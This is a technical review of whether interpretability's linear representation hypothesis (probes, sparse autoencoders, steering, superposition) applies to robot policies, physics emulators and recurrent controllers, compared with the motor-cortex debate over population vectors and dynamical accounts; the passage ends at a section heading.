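# Whether linear features describe neural networks that model motion and control

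## Linear features and the models of motion they are tested on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most of its methods rest on a few assumptions about how networks represent information. The main one is that each concept a network uses corresponds to a direction in a high-dimensional space. Researchers developed these assumptions by studying models of language and images. Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats them as hypotheses that hold in some settings and fail in others. It is less clear whether they hold for networks that predict or produce continuous motion, such as a model that drives a robot arm. Neuroscientists have debated a closely related question about the part of the brain that controls movement for more than a decade.

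### Activations, features and directions

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from other units and outputs a number called its activation. For every input, a layer with $d$ units produces $d$ activations, which are the coordinates of a point in the layer's $d$-dimensional activation space. In a transformer, the design behind most language models and many robot models, the input is a series of tokens (such as fragments of a sentence or patches of an image), and each token has its own point in activation space at every layer.

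A feature is a property of the input or the behaviour that the network represents internally: that a text is in French, that a gripper is closed, how fast a ball is rolling. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions in activation space and that they add up:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector of activations for input $x$, $\phi_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and the coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ is that feature's strength in the input. For example, if "gripper closed" has the direction (1, 0) and "speed" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a closed gripper moving at speed 2 produces the activations (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6).

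*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis, following Smith (2024). The strong version is that all features are linear, but some language models provide a counterexample by representing the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is that some features are linear, which is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data.

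A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more than $d$ features by using directions that overlap slightly. Because of the overlap, a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, at strength $t$, measuring along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A unit that sets negative numbers to zero removes the two false readings and leaves exactly the correct values. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, meaning features that are absent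 from most inputs.

A unit or a learned feature is monosemantic if it responds to one meaning only, and polysemantic if it responds to several. Single units in language models are often polysemantic, and superposition would explain why, since many features then have to share few units. It is not the only possible explanation. Shi and colleagues point out that two features on perpendicular directions, turned 45 degrees away from the units' own axes, also make both units respond to both features:

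$$u_1 = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}, \qquad u_2 = (f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$$

The features do not overlap in this case, and a rotation recovers each one intact. Interpretability researchers work on the assumption that some directions have a single meaning even where no single unit does.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a variable, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$. The researcher runs recorded inputs through the network, saves the activations at some layer, pairs them with the known values of the variable, and picks the weights that minimize the prediction error. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) does this for the robot model π0.5, feeding in each recorded camera image with the robot's joint readings and instruction, and saving the activations of every layer. For a continuous variable, the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variable's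 variation that the probe accounts for; a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The choice of variable can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues recount that in a network trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for "black" and "white" stones were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours" were right 99% of the time.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose a variable in advance. It is a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary of directions. In the version described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), an encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of coefficients and sets the negative ones to zero. A decoder then multiplies each coefficient by its own direction and adds the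 results. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. Afterwards, the researcher looks at which inputs activate each direction and names it. Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries of up to 34 million directions for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and pictures. About 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

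Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the network runs, in order to change what it does. The vector may come from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, from a probe, or from subtracting the activations in one condition from those in another. Fear (2025), in *Physics Steering*, used subtraction on Walrus, a network that predicts how fluids move. Adding the resulting vectors created or removed vortices, and sped simulations up or slowed them down. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from a probe instead. If the probe's estimate $\hat{y}$ exceeds a permitted maximum $y_{\max}$, they add

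$$u = (y_{\max} - \hat{y})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2},$$

which is the smallest vector that brings the estimate back to the limit. The formula guarantees that the probe's estimate changes. Whether the robot's movement changes along with it is something only an experiment can settle.

### Four claims that share the word "linear"

Each of these tools tests a different claim, but researchers call all of these claims linear. In control theory and neuroscience, "linear" also refers to a further claim.

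| Claim | What it states | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | A weighted sum of activations gives the variable | $y \approx w \cdot h + b$ |
| Linear steering | Adding a vector changes the variable as intended | $h \to h + v$ shifts $y$ |
| Sparse sum | Activity is a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary | $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, most $\alpha_i = 0$ |
| Linear dynamics | The next state is a fixed linear function of the present state and input | $h_{t+1} = A h_t + B u_t$ |

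A network can store features as a sparse sum of directions even when linear probes, which take weighted sums of its units, cannot recover them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose there are $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a number of units proportional to $k \log(m/k)$, while linear probes need a number that grows nearly as the square of $k$. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the width needed for nonlinear decoding and nearly quadruples the width needed for linear probes.

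Shi and colleagues give the smallest example, in which one unit holds the difference of two on-off features, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The sign of $h$ shows which feature is on unless both are, so a nonlinear decoder approaches a perfect score as the features become rarer, but the best linear probe never exceeds $R^2 = 1/2$. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports a similar gap in trained networks. On a test of physical understanding with paired videos, linear probes on one family of video models scored roughly 43 to 48%, small nonlinear networks 72 to 88%, and probes that can also compare moments in time above 93%. A low score for a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. The high scores also call for caution, because a powerful probe may be computing the answer itself.

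Linear readout does not imply linear steering. For example, two units in a layer might both encode an arm's speed, while later layers use only one of them. A probe could read speed perfectly from the unused unit, but adding to that unit would not change the network's output. The unused unit could also appear as a clean entry in a sparse dictionary, so being able to write the layer's activations as a sparse sum of features does not guarantee steering either.

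Steering can also work where readout fails. Suppose the arm's speed is the square of one unit's activation, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1. An activation and its negative give the same speed, so no weighted sum predicts speed better than a constant. Yet adding 3 to the activation raises the speed on every input, from at most 1 to at least 4.

Readout and steering can both be perfect even when a layer's activity is not a sparse sum of feature directions. For example, a layer could have seven units, one for each joint angle of an arm, with the angles varying independently. A probe can read every angle, and an added vector can shift any of them. But nearly all the coefficients are nonzero at any given time, and no finite dictionary can reconstruct the activity exactly from fewer than seven entries, except by coincidence.

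Some of these claims do coincide under certain conditions. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Park and colleagues that derives both readout and steering from one definition of distance in activation space. The proof covers only the last layer of a language model, just before the choice of the next word. In experiments, a steering vector that works on familiar inputs may be very weak evidence that the same direction works everywhere, because any smooth function looks linear over a short enough range. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) makes this point and uses unfamiliar inputs as a harder test.

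Linear dynamics is a claim about time. The other claims concern a single moment of activity, what it contains or what happens if someone alters it, whereas linear dynamics relates one moment to the next. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, use a textbook case, a mass pushed along a line:

$$\text{position}_{t+1} = \text{position}_t + \text{velocity}_t, \qquad \text{velocity}_{t+1} = \text{velocity}_t + \text{push}_t$$

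This is a dynamical system, meaning that its current state and input determine how its state changes next. If nobody pushes the mass, it moves by autonomous dynamics, which depend on the current state alone. A network can satisfy linear dynamics but not linear readout. For example, the state of two units can circle the origin at a constant rate, which is a linear rule, while the size of the circle stores how large a movement will be. Each unit averages to zero over a full turn whatever the size of the circle, so a weighted sum of the two cannot recover that size. The reverse occurs in Ger and Barak's nonlinear networks, where the command is a weighted sum of the activations by construction, but the rule that updates those activations is not linear.

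### Networks that predict or produce motion

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) sorts most of these models into two families. Models in the first, such as OpenVLA, divide the range of each command into bins, treat each bin as a token and predict the tokens in order, as a language model does with text. Models in the second, such as π0.5, attach a separate action network to the language model. This network uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps along a learned flow until they form a smooth trajectory. Using tokens lets the robot model reuse the training methods of language models, while flow matching gives finer control.

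This division does not cover every model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares five vision-language-action models and a policy that takes no language, ranging from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. One of these six models outputs continuous commands directly, without flow. A model's design determines where an interpreter has to look for a variable. In π0.5, the action network reads from the language model at every layer, so a variable may be in either network or both.

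A world model is a learned system whose internal representations support prediction or planning. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines two that learn from video. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the internal representation of hidden or future parts of a clip, and VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in missing pixels. Joseph and colleagues chose them over video generators because a generator spreads its computation over many rounds of noise removal, which makes its representations harder to locate.

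Physics emulators predict the next state of a physical system from earlier ones. Walrus, the emulator that Fear steered, is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on data from nineteen physical scenarios, including astrophysics, acoustics and ordinary fluids. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) gave it six successive snapshots of a flow at a time and had it predict the next. Emulators are attractive to study because the equations governing the physical systems are known, so researchers can compare a supposed feature with an exact physical quantity.

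Recurrent controllers are usually much smaller. A recurrent network feeds its own activations back into itself, so its state carries a memory of what came before. In Ger and Barak's version,

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(W h_t + m\,y_{t+1}), \qquad u_{t+1} = z \cdot h_{t+1},$$

where $y$ is what the controller observes, $u$ is the command it sends, and $W$, $m$ and $z$ are learned weights. Their networks have 100 units. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) uses a recurrent layer of 512 units to drive a robot arm with artificial muscles, and *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) applies a controller modelled on an insect's nervous system to a walking humanoid. These are the networks that most resemble the models neuroscientists build of motor cortex.

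### What separates them from language models

The mathematics of superposition relies on each feature being absent most of the time, as most concepts are from most sentences. A robot arm, however, always has a position, a speed and a posture, and zero is still a value of speed. If all $m$ variables are always present and vary independently, storing them along directions takes at least $m$ dimensions, whichever decoder reads them back. A network might avoid this limit by dividing a continuous range into many narrow features, such as "moving slowly to the left", each usually absent. It might also arrange the values along a manifold, a smooth curve or surface in activation space. Reach direction is a natural candidate for this because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same movement, but a straight line would put them at opposite ends.

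Motion models can also differ from language models in their output. Lee and colleagues describe a theoretical argument, due to Jiang and colleagues, that the standard way of training language models to choose the next token favours linear structure, at least in the last layer. The argument covers the choice among a fixed set of tokens, so it might extend to a robot model that writes its actions as tokens, but it does not directly apply to one that produces continuous trajectories. A researcher can name a language feature by reading the passages that activate it, but naming a movement feature may mean watching many episodes of a robot at work and guessing what they have in common.

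Robot models and controllers also run in closed loop, where the network's actions change what it observes next. A video model processing a recorded clip has no such feedback. Ger and Barak trained identical recurrent networks with and without this feedback. One learned by acting on a moving mass and observing the result, and the other learned in open loop by imitating an expert network's commands on random inputs. The imitator's performance on the actual task broke down sharply partway through training and later recovered, while its imitation error improved only slightly. Whether the mass settled or swung out of control depended on both the network and the mass, so it could not be determined from the network's weights alone. Similarly, adding a steering vector at one step changes a robot's movement and therefore its next camera image, which also changes the next activations.

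### The dispute over motor cortex

The motor cortex is the part of the brain that sends movement commands towards the spinal cord and muscles. In the standard experiment, a monkey moves its hand from a central point to one of several targets around it while electrodes record how often neurons fire. Early experiments recorded one neuron at a time, and later ones recorded large populations together. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* (Wang, Chen and Cui, 2022) reviews two readings of these recordings, and *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) writes each as an equation. On the representational reading, firing rates are a function of movement variables, $r(t) = f(m_1(t), \dots, m_n(t))$. This reading focuses on each neuron's tuning, the way its firing rate depends on something outside the brain. For example, the rate may follow the cosine of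 the angle between the reach and the neuron's preferred direction. On the dynamical reading, the population generates movement, and its present activity $h(t)$ determines what comes next: $\tau\,\dot{h}(t) = f(h(t)) + s(t)$, where $s(t)$ is input from elsewhere and $\tau$ sets how fast the activity changes. Supporters of this reading point to population activity that rotates through activation space even during a single reach. They hold that some neurons may correspond to no movement variable, because their activity only helps carry the population to its next state.

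## The view that movement variables are stored as directions

The representational reading of motor cortex is close to a linear representation hypothesis for movement. It holds that neural activity carries variables such as force and direction from moment to moment, and that simple sums can recover them. The recordings behind this reading began in the 1960s. According to *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, a review of research on motor control, the theory that guided them modelled a reach as a series of calculations that turn an intention into a path for the hand and then into commands for muscles. If the brain works this way, the firing of individual neurons should reflect the quantities in those calculations, such as the hand's direction, its velocity and the force it exerts.

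### Force, direction and cosine tuning

Researchers first related the activity of motor cortex neurons to force. In the late 1960s, the physiologist Edward Evarts recorded from these neurons in monkeys as they pushed and pulled a handle. *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements* (Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues, 1982) summarises his findings. Many neurons changed their firing at a fixed time relative to the start of the movement, often firing faster for one direction and slower for the other. Their firing was also related to muscle force. Later work found this relation most clearly in neurons that probably connect directly to the spinal neurons that drive muscles. Because the monkeys moved the handle in only two directions, these experiments could not show how firing varies for directions in between.

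Georgopoulos and colleagues trained four monkeys to move a light handle from the centre of a board to one of eight lamps around it, 45 degrees apart. They tested 606 neurons related to arm movements, and 323 of them were active during the task. In 241 of those, about three quarters, firing was highest for one direction and fell off gradually on either side. They fitted each neuron's rate with a cosine,

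$$r(\theta) = b + a\cos(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of the reach, $b$ is the neuron's average rate, $a$ is the depth of its tuning and $\theta_0$ is its preferred direction. In about three quarters of the tuned neurons, the cosine accounted for at least 70% of the variation between directions. Eight random rates would reach that level only about one time in twenty. The remaining tuned neurons also had a single peak, but a narrower one. Only one neuron fired for just one of the eight directions, so the cortex does not appear to set aside separate neurons for each movement.

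The timing suggests that this activity helps cause the movement. The earliest muscle activity came about 80 milliseconds before the hand moved. About 64% of the neurons had already increased their firing by then for reaches in their preferred direction, so feedback from the moving arm cannot explain the increase.

### The population vector

The firing of a single neuron with cosine tuning doesn't identify the direction of a reach, because the neuron fires equally for reaches 40 degrees to either side of its preferred direction. The population vector resolves this ambiguity by adding together arrows from many neurons. Each neuron's arrow lies along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its firing from baseline. If its firing falls below baseline, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of the arrows points in the estimated direction of the movement.

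Suppose four neurons each have a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a tuning depth of 10, and the monkey reaches at 30 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Contribution (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 90° | 25.0 | +5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | (0, 5.0) |

The contributions add up to about (17.3, 10), which points at exactly 30 degrees before rounding.

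The same example can be written as a sum of features. Expanding the cosine gives the activity of all four neurons as

$$h = (20,20,20,20) + 10\cos\theta\,(1,0,-1,0) + 10\sin\theta\,(0,1,0,-1).$$

An angle takes two directions in activation space, one for its cosine and one for its sine. As the reach direction goes once around the board, the activity goes once around a circle in the plane that these two directions span. Real neurons also have weights for the cosine and sine. Georgopoulos and colleagues fitted one neuron's firing rate as $32.37 + 7.28\sin\theta - 21.34\cos\theta$, which corresponds to a preferred direction of 161 degrees.

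In interpretability terms, the population vector is a pair of linear probes, one for each coordinate of the movement, but its weights come from the neurons' preferred directions instead of being fitted to minimise the error. This works well only if the preferred directions are spread evenly. If we add a fifth neuron to the example, and it also prefers 90 degrees, the sum becomes (17.3, 15), which points at 41 degrees, although the reach is still at 30. A fitted probe would correct this by splitting the weight between the two neurons that prefer 90 degrees.

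In 1986 Georgopoulos's laboratory extended the method to reaches in three dimensions. The cosine rule fitted 224 of 282 neurons, and the population vector computed from those 224 missed the true direction by about 16 degrees on average. With 12 neurons drawn at random from the same set, the error was about 30 degrees. In a related experiment, monkeys had to wait before moving to a target they could already see, and the vector pointed towards the target during the wait. Because the arm was still, this is some of the best evidence that the activity carries information about a planned movement. However, the laboratory recorded the neurons in the three-dimensional study one at a time and combined them afterwards, so the 16 degrees describes average activity over repeated reaches, not how precisely the cortex specifies a single reach.

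Direction is not the only variable that fits this scheme. *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching* reports that the firing of single neurons also follows the changing speed of the hand, and combines both variables in one equation. Such an equation can take the form

$$r = b + s\,\bigl(c + a\cos(\theta - \theta_0)\bigr) = b + c\,s + p\,v_x + q\,v_y,$$

where $s$ is speed, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the two components of velocity, and the other letters are constants that differ between neurons. Across a population, this gives three directions in activation space. Speed needs a direction of its own because it is the length of the velocity vector, $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$, which no weighted sum of $v_x$ and $v_y$ can equal for every movement.

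It has been harder to settle which variables the neurons follow. Georgopoulos and colleagues noted in 1982 that moving the handle in a given direction also took force in roughly the same direction, so their experiment could not fully separate the two. *Motor directional tuning across brain areas* describes a later experiment in which monkeys pressed on a handle that did not move, while steady loads acted on it from various directions. Both single neurons and the population vector were tuned to the direction of the net force. In another experiment, which Wang and colleagues review, monkeys made the same movements with the hand in three postures, so the same direction required different muscles. About half of the neurons kept their preferred direction. The cortex may therefore carry both kinds of variable at once, which the representational reading allows. But the results also show that a variable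 can easily look encoded because it is correlated with another one.

### Decoders in brain-machine interfaces

A brain-machine interface uses this kind of decoder in real time. Electrodes record many neurons at once, a computer converts their firing into a movement, and a cursor or robot arm carries it out. In the population vector version, the computer repeats the sum above for every short interval. Wang and colleagues point out that linear decoders stay stable and efficient even though single neurons respond in varied, nonlinear ways. This may be because a large population covers the preferred directions evenly, or because each neuron mixes several variables, which spreads the activity over enough dimensions for a weighted sum to isolate each variable.

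This is a strong argument for linear readout. If a few fixed weighted sums recover the intended movement well enough to drive a device, the information is available in linear form during the movement, not just in averages over repeated trials.

A decoder's success at moving a cursor is weaker evidence that the cortex itself uses the decoder's directions to control the arm. A decoder can work from a reliable correlation alone. The user can also see the cursor, correct its errors, and learn to produce whatever activity the decoder responds to. Because the decoder moves the cursor, changing the activity along its directions changes the movement by construction. When someone moves their own arm, the spinal cord and muscles turn cortical activity into movement instead, and they may respond to other directions.

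The interface does show how a linear readout constrains the activity that feeds into it. A change in firing with no component along the decoder's directions has no immediate effect on the cursor. One explanation of linear features in language models relies on the same property of linear readouts.

### Why linear links might produce linear features

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) traces linear features to the transformer architecture. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, multiplies the vectors it passes on by a fixed matrix. The score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the final vector's entries. Information therefore passes through several linear steps on its way to the output.

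Their main theorem concerns any feature that such a link can read. Let $h(c)$ be the activations in context $c$, and let $f(c)$ be the value of the feature there, for instance whether the text is about France. The theorem assumes that one set of weights $w$ reads the feature in every context:

$$w \cdot h(c) = g(f(c)),$$

where $g$ assigns a number to each value. Now take two contexts with the same value, such as a sentence that names France and one that mentions "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Both give the same reading, so $w \cdot (h(c_1) - h(c_2)) = 0$. The two activation vectors may differ in any way that is perpendicular to $w$, but they must agree along $w$. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the relevant information lies in a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) that is the same in all contexts.

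The proof assumes linear decodability, which is most of what needs explaining. If the same weighted sum recovers a feature everywhere, its weights already define a fixed direction along which the feature can be read. The theorem doesn't establish which features a network will pass on in this way, or whether the network also stores the same information elsewhere in a nonlinear form.

A second argument for many features being linear is about capacity. A language model may have 50,000 possible tokens but only 4,000 dimensions, so the tokens cannot all have perpendicular directions. According to Saurez and colleagues, the efficient solution is for tokens to share directions for attributes they have in common, so "dog" and "cat" share a direction for being a mammal. As with superposition in general, this does little harm if the attributes are sparse.

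Their experiments on language models are consistent with this view, but the results varied by task. They took a direction from the name of each class, such as an emotion, and used it to classify examples that did not mention the name. With the best attention head of LLaMA3-8B, this method assigned countries to the correct one of five continental groups 83% of the time, but sentences to the correct one of six emotions only 52% of the time.

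In another experiment, they trained a small transformer to divide numbers in modular arithmetic, where counting returns to zero after 96, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. In one run, the output network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a model with a nonlinear output network can develop linear structure but doesn't need it.

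The same freedom exists inside an ordinary transformer. Its nonlinear layers begin with weighted sums, but they can combine several of them into a quantity that no single weighted sum would give. For example, if a variable is the absolute value of an activation $h$, two units can compute it, since $|h| = \max(0,h) + \max(0,-h)$. A feature that only such layers use need not have its own direction. Saurez and colleagues limit their claim to linear links, and note that the part of attention that determines which tokens to draw on may work differently.

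### Applying the argument to a robot policy

Vision-language-action models that output movements as tokens come closest to meeting the theorem's premises, but the theorem puts little constraint on their geometry. Saurez and colleagues show that a feature with $K$ linearly separable values needs at most $K-1$ dimensions. This means a single direction for a yes-or-no feature, but up to 99 dimensions for a speed divided into 100 bins. One direction could be enough for the speed too, though the architecture doesn't require it. If the activations represent the speed $t$ along a line, and bin number $k$ has the score $2kt - k^2$, the bin nearest to $t$ always gets the highest score.

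A policy with a continuous action network, such as π0.5, shares some of the premises. If the action network is a transformer, it also has a residual stream and linear links in its attention, including the links through which it reads the language model. Suppose that its last layer is linear as well. That layer doesn't output the movement directly, but only the shift for each of the $K$ steps of flow matching, which begins with the noise $a_0$:

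$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \frac{1}{K}\,(W h_k + q), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1.$$

Here $h_k$ is the last layer's activity at step $k$, and $W$ and $q$ are fixed weights. A fixed direction in the last layer gives the size of the current shift. The final movement is the starting noise plus all the shifts, so the activity at a single step doesn't determine it. Adding a vector $v$ to the last layer at every step directly moves the result by $Wv$. But each later step also receives the altered trajectory as input, so the network may cancel or amplify the change.

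The linear output layer also gives a reason to expect directions only for the variables that the policy outputs. If those are joint commands, the hand's position need not be stored as a direction. For an arm with two segments of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ and joint angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the hand's horizontal position is $l_1\cos\alpha + l_2\cos(\alpha+\beta)$. A policy can output correct joint commands without computing this sum. It might still represent the hand's position linearly, perhaps because that helps it compare the hand with an object in the camera image, but the reason would then be the task rather than the output layer.

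The capacity argument is even weaker. An arm with seven joints needs seven output values at each moment, and a layer with a thousand units has ample room for seven perpendicular directions. Any pressure to share directions must come from the many objects, instructions and situations that the policy has to tell apart. These arguments therefore give more reason to expect linear features for concepts in the language model's part of a policy than for movement variables in the action network.

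### How firmly researchers hold the assumption

Few interpretability researchers now defend the strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature is linear. Barez and colleagues argue that the success of probes, steering and sparse autoencoders across many models supports the weak version, and they call the hypothesis a useful approximation. Their definition of a feature allows any geometric structure in activation space, including curved ones. They also warn against treating a direction that works as the only representation of a concept. For example, a vector that makes a language model refuse requests may be one of several ways the model represents refusal.

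Researchers disagree more openly about superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic units in InceptionV1, an early image model that supplied some of the best-known evidence for it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for language models. These results are consistent with linear features, because the axis of a single unit is also a direction. If the results extend to motion models, researchers could study those models one unit at a time, as Evarts did with motor cortex.

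Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the most ambitious use of the assumption. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main goal was once to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that it now prioritises research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team changed its priorities for these reasons, not because it found that features are nonlinear. Still, some newer tools depend less on a dictionary of directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another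 to reconstruct the vector from the description.

### Predictions for a motion model

The weak version of the hypothesis is hard to refute, so researchers have to name the variables before they test it. If a motion model stores hand velocity as directions, a probe fitted on some movements should predict hand velocity in other movements with the same weights, even at new speeds and from new starting positions. Adding a multiple of the matching vector to the model's activations should also change the velocity in proportion to that multiple, whatever the movement.

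The prediction is different for an angle, because no fixed vector added to the firing rates can turn every reach by the same angle. In the four-neuron example, adding (−3.66, 3.66, 3.66, −3.66) turns the decoded direction from 30 to 60 degrees and leaves the length of the population vector unchanged. During a reach at 210 degrees, the same addition turns the decoded direction the other way, to about 186 degrees, and makes the vector 24% longer, even though it changes the two coordinates by the same amounts as before. An experimenter who tried to steer direction with one vector would therefore fail on some reaches, even if the network stored velocity perfectly linearly.

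## The view that activity generates movement without encoding its variables

In recordings from motor cortex, neurons rarely follow the same variable in every situation, so their tuning is not strong evidence of a code. By 2000, physiologists had linked the firing of these neurons to force, hand position and velocity, acceleration, target position and distance, arm posture and the order of movements in a sequence. Some began to suspect that tuning is a side effect of producing muscle commands.

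### Tuning that changes

*Movement Parameters and Neural Activity in Motor Cortex and Area 5* (1994) predicted the firing of 290 motor cortex neurons from a weighted sum of the target's direction and the hand's position, velocity and acceleration, allowing a time shift of up to 200 milliseconds either way. The median $R^2$ was 0.58, so the sum left about 40% of the variation in a typical neuron's firing unexplained.

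A neuron's relation to a variable can also change from one movement to another. For *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* (2022), Saxena, Russo and colleagues recorded 101 neurons while two monkeys turned a hand pedal forwards or backwards at a range of speeds. In 33 neurons the response grew with speed in both directions, and in 24 it shrank in both. In the other 44, it grew with speed in one direction and shrank in the other. In *Saving the baby*, a 1992 reply to commentators, the physiologist Eberhard Fetz writes that the more situations researchers use to confirm that neurons code a variable, the fewer neurons correlate with it consistently.

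Churchland and Cunningham report in *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches* that the reach that made a neuron fire most typically changed during a trial. For example, a neuron might fire most for rightward reaches while the monkey waited, but most for leftward reaches once the arm moved.

A supporter of the representational reading can answer that neurons encode several variables, and perhaps different ones at different moments. Each added variable improves the fit, but a long enough list of variables can fit almost any activity, so a better fit doesn't show that the brain uses them.

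### How driving muscles can look like coding

Fetz starts with cells that clearly affect muscles. If muscle activity rises briefly, on average, just after a cell fires, the cell probably helps to drive that muscle. These cells fire in many different patterns, some of which look nothing like the force their muscles produce, even though one would expect such cells to have the most straightforward relation to movement.

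This is less strange if the muscle responds to a sum. Suppose two cells drive one muscle, and the muscle needs the activity $m(t)$. The cells could fire as

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}m + s, \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}m - s,$$

where $s(t)$ is any signal at all. The two copies of $s$ cancel, and the muscle receives exactly $m$. A physiologist who records only the first cell would look for the meaning of its whole pattern, including $s$, which has no effect on the muscle.

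Fetz doesn't conclude that recording single neurons is useless or that no neuron codes anything. The steady firing of some cells follows static force more linearly than the motor units that produce the force do. Fetz proposes training an artificial network on the same task and studying its hidden units, because researchers can trace the connections of these units, while they can only guess at the function of a recorded neuron.

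In 2000 the neuroscientist Emanuel Todorov showed how much apparent coding a purely muscle-driving cortex could produce. In Todorov's model, cortical neurons simply add up to activate muscles. A muscle pulls less strongly when it is already short, and less strongly still while it is shortening. To produce the force a movement needs, the cortex therefore has to send extra activation that depends on the hand's position and velocity. Along one dimension, the net cortical output $p$ has to satisfy

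$$p(t-\Delta) = f(t) + m\,\ddot{x}(t) + b\,\dot{x}(t) + k\,x(t),$$

where $x$ is the hand's position, $f$ is the force it exerts on outside objects, $m$, $b$ and $k$ are the arm's mass, damping and stiffness, and $\Delta$ is a delay of about 100 milliseconds.

Todorov used values close to those of a human arm, with a mass of 1 kilogram, damping of 10 newton-seconds per metre and stiffness of 50 newtons per metre. In a 10-centimetre reach that lasts half a second and has a smooth, bell-shaped speed profile, speed peaks at about 0.375 metres per second and acceleration at about 2.3 metres per second squared. The velocity term then peaks at about 3.75 newtons and the acceleration term at about 2.3 newtons. The population therefore seems to encode velocity, although every neuron in the model commands a muscle. When the hand pushes against a fixed object, only $f$ changes, and the same neurons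 seem to encode force.

The model also reproduced the results of the 1994 regression study, which had labelled each neuron by the variable that fitted it best. Direction was the best fit for 47% of motor cortex neurons and acceleration for only 6%, which seemed to be evidence against the idea that the cortex controls force. Todorov simulated 290 neurons with no separate signal for target direction, and the same analysis labelled 43% of them as direction neurons. That share fell to 19% when the analysis used the true firing rates, so much of the error came from how it smoothed and transformed the spikes. The rest came from correlations between the candidate variables, since a mixture of position, velocity and acceleration can resemble target direction more than it resembles any one of the three.

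Linear probes on a robot controller could mislead in the same way. If the controller sends torques to joints with friction, the torques must include a part that grows with joint speed. A probe could then recover some information about speed from the torque command alone, even if the network doesn't represent speed separately.

Todorov's argument shows only that these correlations can arise without coding. The model predicts a population average, not the patterns of single neurons. Critics also objected that its treatment of stiffness makes even an inactive muscle pull on the arm like a large spring. In the model, cortical activity drives the muscles directly, so the model needs some extra gate to explain why neurons can be active long before the arm moves.

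### Preparation as a starting state

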